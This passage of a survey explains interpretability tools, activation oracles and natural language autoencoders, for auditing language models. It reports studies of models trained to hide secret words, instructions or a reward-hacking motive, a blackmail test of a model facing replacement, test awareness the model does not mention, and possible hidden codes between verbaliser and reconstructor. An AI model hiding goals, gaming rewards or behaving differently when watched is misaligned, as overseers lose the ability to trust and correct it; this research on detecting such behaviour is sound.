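Mayne and colleagues' prediction score doesn't depend on finding one missing cause. They computed it from 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. The two patients in a pair might differ only in age, for example. Five other language models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation.

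The explanations made the predictions more accurate for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

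The explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9 per cent for the commercial ones. In the income task, such errors were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly struggling to describe how they used the relevant facts, rather than concealing a social bias.

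These results don't conflict with the hint experiments, because the paired cases contained no hints. A model could describe how it weighs age and cholesterol well enough to help a reader and still fail to mention a professor's opinion that had changed its answer.

In a more demanding test, the model makes the prediction itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model for an edit to the input that would change its answer, then checks whether the edit does change the answer. It also measures how small the edit is and how well it matches the evidence that people consider relevant. If the loan model from earlier could produce such edits, it might propose a higher income for a refused applicant, but it would still refuse the loan if the postcode stayed the same.

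## Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal state

A chain of thought contains only what a model writes, and developers can train a model to leave things out. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow set of examples. Each copy hints at a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never says it, even when a user demands it. Karvonen and colleagues gave a copy's activations to a second language model, called an activation oracle, and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, although the word appeared nowhere in the text.

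Activation oracles are a kind of verbaliser, a tool that puts a model's activations at one moment into words. Feature labels, by contrast, describe the parts of a network in advance. With an oracle, the user chooses the question. If the answers were true, someone could fill in Chalmers's thought log by asking what the model believes or intends.

### Putting activations into a prompt

The idea began with methods that needed no training. Patchscopes, from 2024, takes an activation from the target model and puts it into a copy of that model while the copy reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the copy continues with "Paris", the activation presumably represented Paris. LatentQA, from the same year, trained the copy to answer questions about activations, using examples about the instructions a target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Karvonen and colleagues kept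 this design but trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Describe the tone the target model has to take |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 336,000 | Say whether a film review is positive |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Write the words that came just before or after |

The third kind needs no human labels, because any text supplies both the activations and the right answer.

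A question to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are placeholders for three activations from layer 18 of the target model. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one of these activations to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder. If **h** is the oracle's activation, **v** is the target's, and ‖·‖ stands for length, the result is

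**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖

Suppose **h** is (3, 4), which has length 5, and **v** is (0, 20). Dividing **v** by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), so **h**′ is (3, 9). If **v** were (0, 2), the result would be the same. This rescaling lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size, but it discards the size of **v**. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing **h** with **v**, as LatentQA does, but activations at the placeholders then grew about 100,000-fold during training.

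The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model. It is a copy of the target with a small set of extra weights. Training those weights for Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, took about ten hours on one H100 chip. The training activations came only from the original model, so none came from a model with a secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen2.5-7B. On three yes-or-no tasks outside its training, the new oracle was right 84 to 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

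### Secret words, hidden instructions and bad advice

The oracle scored 21 per cent on the secret words, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B models followed hidden instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59 per cent of these instructions, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. In a third test, models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the oracle again did better than the earlier methods.

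Another, crude approach ignores the activations and has the model continue a user's message that begins with "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best approach of this sort on only two of the three tests.

The hidden instructions are weaker evidence of access to a model's internals than the secret words, because the instructions are in the prompt, written in base64, a standard encoding that any computer can reverse. An oracle might therefore recover the encoded text from the activations and decode it.

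Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They ran each model and its original version on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An AI agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, and another model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

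The average grade was 2, the same as for an earlier method that needs adjusting for each task. A grade of 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the maximum, since only one of the six models misbehaved outside its subject. But an agent could get a 3 by naming the subject and hinting that something was wrong with it. That was possible for all six models, because each had been taught to give bad advice within its subject.

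### Controls for privileged information

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* used a series of controls to test whether Patchscopes and LatentQA reveal anything beyond what the target model's input and output already show.

The first control removes the activations. Earlier studies had tested verbalisers on facts. For example, the target reads about the United States and the verbaliser has to name the currency. The researchers gave a model the text and the question directly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 per cent accuracy this way across six kinds of fact. With activations instead of the text, it scored 64 per cent under LatentQA and 38 per cent under Patchscopes. Ministral 8B scored 68 per cent from the text alone, 61 with LatentQA and 27 with Patchscopes. A model that already knows the US currency doesn't need another model's activations to answer such a question.

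A verbaliser doesn't receive the text, but it might reconstruct it from the activations. To test this, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from layer 15 activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, Llama again averaged about 64 per cent. LatentQA's success on these facts could therefore come entirely from recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

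For the next control, the researchers needed facts that the target knew and the verbaliser didn't. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, each with a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. The target then read only a person's name, and the verbaliser answered questions about that person. There were three versions of the data. In one, the facts fit common stereotypes about the name. In another, the researchers shuffled them among the people. In the last, even the foods and countries were imaginary. These are the average scores over the six facts for Llama:

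| Method | Stereotyped facts | Shuffled facts | Imaginary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and question only | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| LatentQA | 33% | 3.5% | 0% |

Patchscopes had an advantage because it gave one answer per layer and was marked correct if any of them was right. That may explain its score of 12 per cent, which came mostly from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers.

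The shuffled version shows where the verbalisers got their answers. A later copy of this dataset, for example, moves a man called Ahmed Hassan from Egypt to Italy. A verbaliser that read the target's activations would answer Italy, whereas one that guessed from the name might answer Egypt. The verbalisers' answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled facts the target had learned.

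The zeros for imaginary facts are harder to interpret because the target's activations may not have contained the facts in a usable form. The researchers therefore taught the verbaliser the facts as well, using a new set of 200 people and at most ten options per question. LatentQA averaged 24 per cent and Patchscopes 35 per cent. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged 25 per cent, so the activations may not have contained much information about the facts.

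Finally, they reversed the roles, so that the verbaliser knew the imaginary facts and the target did not. A faithful verbaliser should have failed, because the facts were not in the target. LatentQA averaged 27 per cent and Patchscopes 37, slightly more than when the target knew the facts. This rough comparison gives no sign that the target's knowledge made any difference. Of all the controls, this one casts the most doubt on using a verbaliser to learn what another model knows.

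None of these experiments used activation oracles. In response, Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled dataset, which was not public, and tested their oracles on it. For the models with downloadable weights, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training data. It reached 35 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shuffling removes any help from stereotypes, so the oracles were probably reading some information from the activations, though not much. The target models answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no answer.

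The secret-word test has a built-in control. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that without activations the oracle would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. Reconstructing the text wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the word. All four oracles they tested scored well above 5 per cent, which is good evidence that these answers depend on the activations.

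### Vague answers and text inversion

Most things an auditor wants to know are less clear-cut than a secret word. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, applied the published oracles to Qwen3 models as they reasoned through ordinary problems, asking, for example, whether the model was uncertain and about what. A language model judge rated 49.4 per cent of the answers vague or generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" would fit almost any maths problem.

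The oracle's more specific answers were often made up. While one model was working out arrangements of plates around a table, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned eggs laid by two hens. The wording of these answers doesn't distinguish them from correct ones.

An oracle's answer can be correct and still reveal little, because the oracle may have only reconstructed the words near an activation and paraphrased them. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle's answer is that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, an auditor could have learned as much by reading the text. Oracles are especially prone to text inversion because 600,000 of their training examples require them to produce nearby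 words.

Jakkli and colleagues designed three tests in which reconstructing the text would not help. In one, the model received an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote it. The oracle replied "the number 10" whether the answer was −8,369 or 138. Activations can contain information about an answer before the model writes it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had features for the last digit of a sum before it answered. But nobody checked whether Qwen's activations contained such information, or whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely replies.

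In another test, a model changed its answer to suit a user's stated preference and gave reasons that did not mention the user. The researchers measured how well the oracle detected this using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of flattery gets a higher score than a case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle reached 0.60 when it had activations from the whole response. A simple classifier reached 0.77, though the researchers tested it on its training examples.

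The remaining test compared identical words in different contexts. One version of a puzzle included the length and width of a swimming pool, and another left them out. Both solutions contained the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", and the oracle received only the activations for that phrase. It answered that information was missing in 59 per cent of the complete cases and 57 per cent of the incomplete ones, and it gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. The test is demanding because the activations for a few neutral words may contain little information about what the puzzle left out.

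The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues chose 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10 per cent of the answers were specific and correct, and half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a model could answer from the text. Then they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the phrase the oracle was reading.

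An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge, as the earlier verbalisers did. Jakkli and colleagues asked about subjects that Qwen models avoid or lie about, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle's answers were at least as good when it received no activations. It was a modified copy of Qwen, so it knew the same facts, and its training seems to have made it less reluctant to state them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

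Oracles may do so well on models with secrets partly because they can detect a small, constant push to a model's activations. When researchers steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it appeared in the text. Fine-tuning a model on a single secret may add a similar push. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found evidence of this, as classifiers could identify which secret word a model had learned even from its activations on unrelated requests. An oracle that detects a constant push may still miss a thought that occurs only once. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using secret-word models whose fine-tuning data was 90 per cent ordinary conversation.

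### Better training data and AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the vagueness to the training data inherited from LatentQA. The questions in that data are about details of the instructions, which may be impossible to recover from the activations an oracle receives, so an oracle that has to answer them learns to guess.

Bauer and colleagues replaced this data with questions about the target model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained the oracle to predict text written by the target instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength with which the program adds them.

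Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure the effect. Its eleven tests include secret words, flattery, missing information and identical words in different contexts. The average score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205 on a similar scale. These are clear improvements from a low starting point, though Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. The benefit of using several layers is uncertain, because the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports no substantial gain from it.

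Bauer and colleagues dispute the poor result on flattery. They found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, which makes their accuracy look like guessing. On their version of the task, the original oracle's answers had an accuracy of 0.50, but the probabilities behind those answers had an AUC of 0.83. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC. The two results could be compatible if Jakkli and colleagues calculated theirs from the oracle's stated answers rather than its probabilities.

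Giving the oracle more activations also helped. Its explanations of why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one token's activation and 2.10 with fifty. The fifty-token score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it was asked the same question with the full text.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they once trained a comparison model on the text alone, without activations, and that it performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of this run to treat it as strong evidence. For anyone who wants to use oracles to monitor models, this is the most important comparison, and it still needs a proper test. They also found that oracles trained on a particular task could match simple classifiers but never clearly beat them.

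Some newer training methods could reward text inversion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a verbaliser to invent less, using rewards from a judge that compares its output with the text the target model had processed, so a verbaliser that only reconstructed the text would score well. Other researchers train verbalisers to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activations. Text inversion cannot explain a result in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where such a verbaliser gave different answers for three models that had different secret words but had processed the same text.

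### How sure an oracle should be

Karvonen and colleagues noted that their oracle often gives answers with little basis, because its training never taught it to express doubt. Users could act on the reliable answers if they could identify them, for example by a confidence score. Such a score is calibrated if answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time.

Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of getting a confidence score for an oracle's answers, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each of four oracles. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 didn't work. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave 100 almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when its answers were wrong than when they were right.

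Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle's stated confidence was 100 per cent for both a right and a wrong answer, but 75 per cent of its repeated answers agreed in the first case and only 10 per cent in the second. Bauer and colleagues tried a similar filter with an oracle that named the secret word correctly 46.6 per cent of the time. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but the filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

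If the auditor already has a list of possible words, the oracle can score each of them instead of writing freely. This raised accuracy for every oracle:

| Target model | Right when writing freely | Right when choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Most of the wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.5, the candidate word "blue" 0.15 and the other 19 candidates 0.05 in total. Its free answer is "secret". If the choice is limited to the 20 candidates, "blue" has a probability of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75 per cent. An oracle can therefore recover more from the activations than its written answer shows.

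However, an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues suggest ranking the free-form answers by agreement and checking the top ones by hand. The auditor also has to choose a layer without knowing which one works. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6 per cent with activations from halfway through the model and 41 per cent with activations from three-quarters of the way through. Torrielli and colleagues could choose the better layer only because they knew the secret words.

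Agreement can also mislead because an oracle may repeat the same word whatever it reads. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, for one base model, descriptions of versions fine-tuned on other words still mentioned "book" 40 per cent of the time. A correct "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than a correct "moon", and researchers need to check how often an answer appears for models it doesn't fit.

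### Blindness to a familiar concept

An oracle trained on activations from the model being audited should be better at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this with copies of Qwen3-8B that had the secret words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They trained some oracles on the original model and others on the copies.

The clearest results came from copies fine-tuned only on the hinting game. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94 per cent of cases. The figure was 71 per cent for an oracle trained on a copy with a different word, and only 35 per cent for one trained on a copy with the same word. These scores aren't comparable with the 21 per cent for Gemma, because here the oracle also read activations from the model's replies. When a reply was a hint, the oracle could have guessed the word from it.

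Each oracle's failure was specific to the word it had been trained on. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

The information still reached the oracle. A simple classifier could identify the secret word from the oracle's activations late in its processing, even though the oracle ranked the word as unlikely at that point. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid training's changes to the oracle, one group of layers at a time. Undoing them in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability most consistently, so training had apparently changed how the oracle turns that information into an answer.

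One plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in all of the oracle's training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question. Ignoring it would have improved the oracle's performance during training. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test this explanation directly. They also used only one small model and five words, and inserted the activations at layer 18 instead of near the start. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

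An auditor can reduce this risk by using an oracle trained on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Bauer and colleagues suggest training future oracles directly on fine-tuned models so that the oracles better detect what fine-tuning has changed, but that kind of training produced the blindness here.

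## Natural language autoencoders, which describe an internal state and rebuild it from the words

A natural language autoencoder uses two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. Unlike an activation oracle, an autoencoder doesn't need questions, whose wording can suggest an answer, or training examples for which researchers already know what the activations represent.

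Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released the model. Slava Chalnev had independently developed almost the same design and published it in March 2026 as "cycle-consistent activation oracles".

### From an activation to words and back

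The method uses three copies of the target model. The first stays unchanged and supplies an activation *h*, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second becomes the verbaliser. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and a program inserts the activation in place of one token. The third becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It reads the description, but not the original text, and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

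loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

A program first rescales every activation to length 1, so the method ignores differences in size. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

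Suppose there are only two activations, with two numbers each, so that their average is (0.5, 0.5):

| Original | Rebuilt from the description | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The loss is 0.2 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.6. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

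This loss does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. If the verbaliser wrote "cheese" for every text about Paris, and the reconstructor learned to turn "cheese" into the activation for Paris, the loss would be zero even though every description would be false. Strings of random letters could work just as well. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose.

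### Starting from Claude's guesses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on English summaries to keep the descriptions readable. They cut passages of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's summary from the activation for the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. This training alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

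Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the target model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes the first more likely, whether or not it is true. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its initial style. Chalnev used a similar sequence, but began with question-answering and nearby-text examples like those used to train oracles.

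Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. Some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions about the text rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would do well on all these tests, so the tests can't show that a description adds any information beyond the text.

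### A rhyme, a reply in Russian and a wrong tool result

Opus 4.6 followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku was already considering "rabbit" at the end of the first line. The description of Opus's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme. But the description also contained invented details, including a quotation about wearing a white jacket.

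To test whether the plan was real, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations. The researchers took the difference between them, Δ, and steered Opus with it at the line break:

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the steering. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus.

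A push towards "mouse" might make that word more likely in any sentence, whether or not Opus had planned to use it. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the change to steer Opus at a single token of the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random push, even though the edit contained no instruction to pick an odd number. This is better evidence that the description had captured something Opus was using. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

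Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before Opus used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. Opus seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English.

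The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder, but only retraining without those examples could prove that they caused the language switching.

In the third case, a user gave Opus a sum and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

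The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't test their conclusion about intent.

### Test awareness that a model does not mention

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it would in real use. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But the autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

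To measure this kind of awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a response as aware if at least one description indicated that Opus recognised a test. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those Opus never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai.

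These percentages are hard to interpret because a response counts as showing awareness if just one of its 50 descriptions does. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, of responses with no awareness. Such errors must be much rarer in real conversations, at most about one in 5,000, because the overall rate there is so low. They could be more common in programming tasks or exam questions, which look more like tests. The researchers' examples of awareness include the phrase "consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise the format without concluding that anyone was testing it.

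Changes in the rate are therefore more informative than the rate itself. When the researchers steered Opus towards or away from awareness that it was being tested, the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on each, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

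The method also missed test awareness that Opus had put into words. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than Opus mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to Opus's remarks about a test didn't mention one, so a low rate of detected awareness is weak evidence that a model is unaware.

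### An audit for a hidden motive

Anthropic's researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training. The training texts described an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide the reason.

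Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to discover why this model behaved oddly. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions that linked it to known flaws in reward models.

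The autoencoder helped the agent connect the odd behaviours, but did not help it find significantly more of them. It also didn't help when the agent could search the texts describing the invented study, because a simple search found those texts almost immediately. The method is therefore most useful to an auditor who doesn't have the training data or doesn't know what to look for in it.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activations, just as oracles based on Qwen answered questions about Falun Gong without any activations. But an autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, though it often mentioned particular flaws. The choice of layer should have mattered less if the verbaliser were recalling the study. Either source would help an auditor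 discover the motive, but the auditor would need the activations to show that it influenced a particular reply.

### Which claims are true

Researchers can check what a description claims about the text the target model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out such claims and judge them. Those about the general theme were more often true than those about names or details. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who repeated the training on a smaller model in July 2026, give these shares for Opus 4.6:

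| Kind of claim | Invented example for a text about a cancelled flight | True of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is a travel complaint | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions Lisbon | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains the words "I want a full refund" | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

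Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two other signs that a claim is true. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The effect of deletion varies too much to show whether any single claim is true. All these signs were found in claims about the text, and nobody knows how well they work for claims about a model's thoughts.

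Descriptions can be useful even when most of their claims are false or unsupported. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text. Yet another language model, reading only the descriptions, could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. In one example, the text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader of the description would learn that the text reveals somebody's real name, but not what the name is.

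More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

### The check for hidden codes

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that people can't read, for example by using the order of paragraphs to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow over training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model reword descriptions from one released autoencoder. The rebuilt activations moved only 2.1 per cent of the distance to those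 for a different conversation.

These results are good evidence against codes that depend on word order or exact phrasing, but they can't rule out a code made of false statements. If the verbaliser regularly wrote about cheese when the text was about Paris, the French translation would still be about cheese, and the reconstructor could still recover Paris.

### Rebuilding activations from false descriptions

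Zhang and Turner, cited by Lek and colleagues, tested how much the autoencoder depends on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only these starting summaries. In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

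False statements that varied with the text were much more persistent. For another version, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. An advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, led Claude to write about Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. This is how that version compared with one that started from ordinary summaries:

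| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Claims true of the text before | Claims true of the text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up rebuilding activations almost equally well, although the claims from one were about ten times as likely to be true. A high FVE is therefore very poor evidence that a description is true.

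Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. A few true details may be enough to rebuild the state, since Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when it had to make false statements. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of the summaries, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Or the false claims may vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn, as in the cheese example.

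The experiment used only one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 were true much more often, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. So the experiment weakens the case for reconstruction as a test of truth more than it weakens the findings about Opus, which other methods also supported.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point from a philosophical perspective. Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and a false description can pass that test, just as a passport number identifies its holder without describing them.

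Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could identify which of two descriptions better matched a real activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the wrong description came from another conversation, but only 60.2 per cent of the time when the wrong description differed from the right one in a single claim. The second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is compatible with guessing. Someone using such an autoencoder could tell which conversation a description belonged to, but might not notice that one important claim in it was false.

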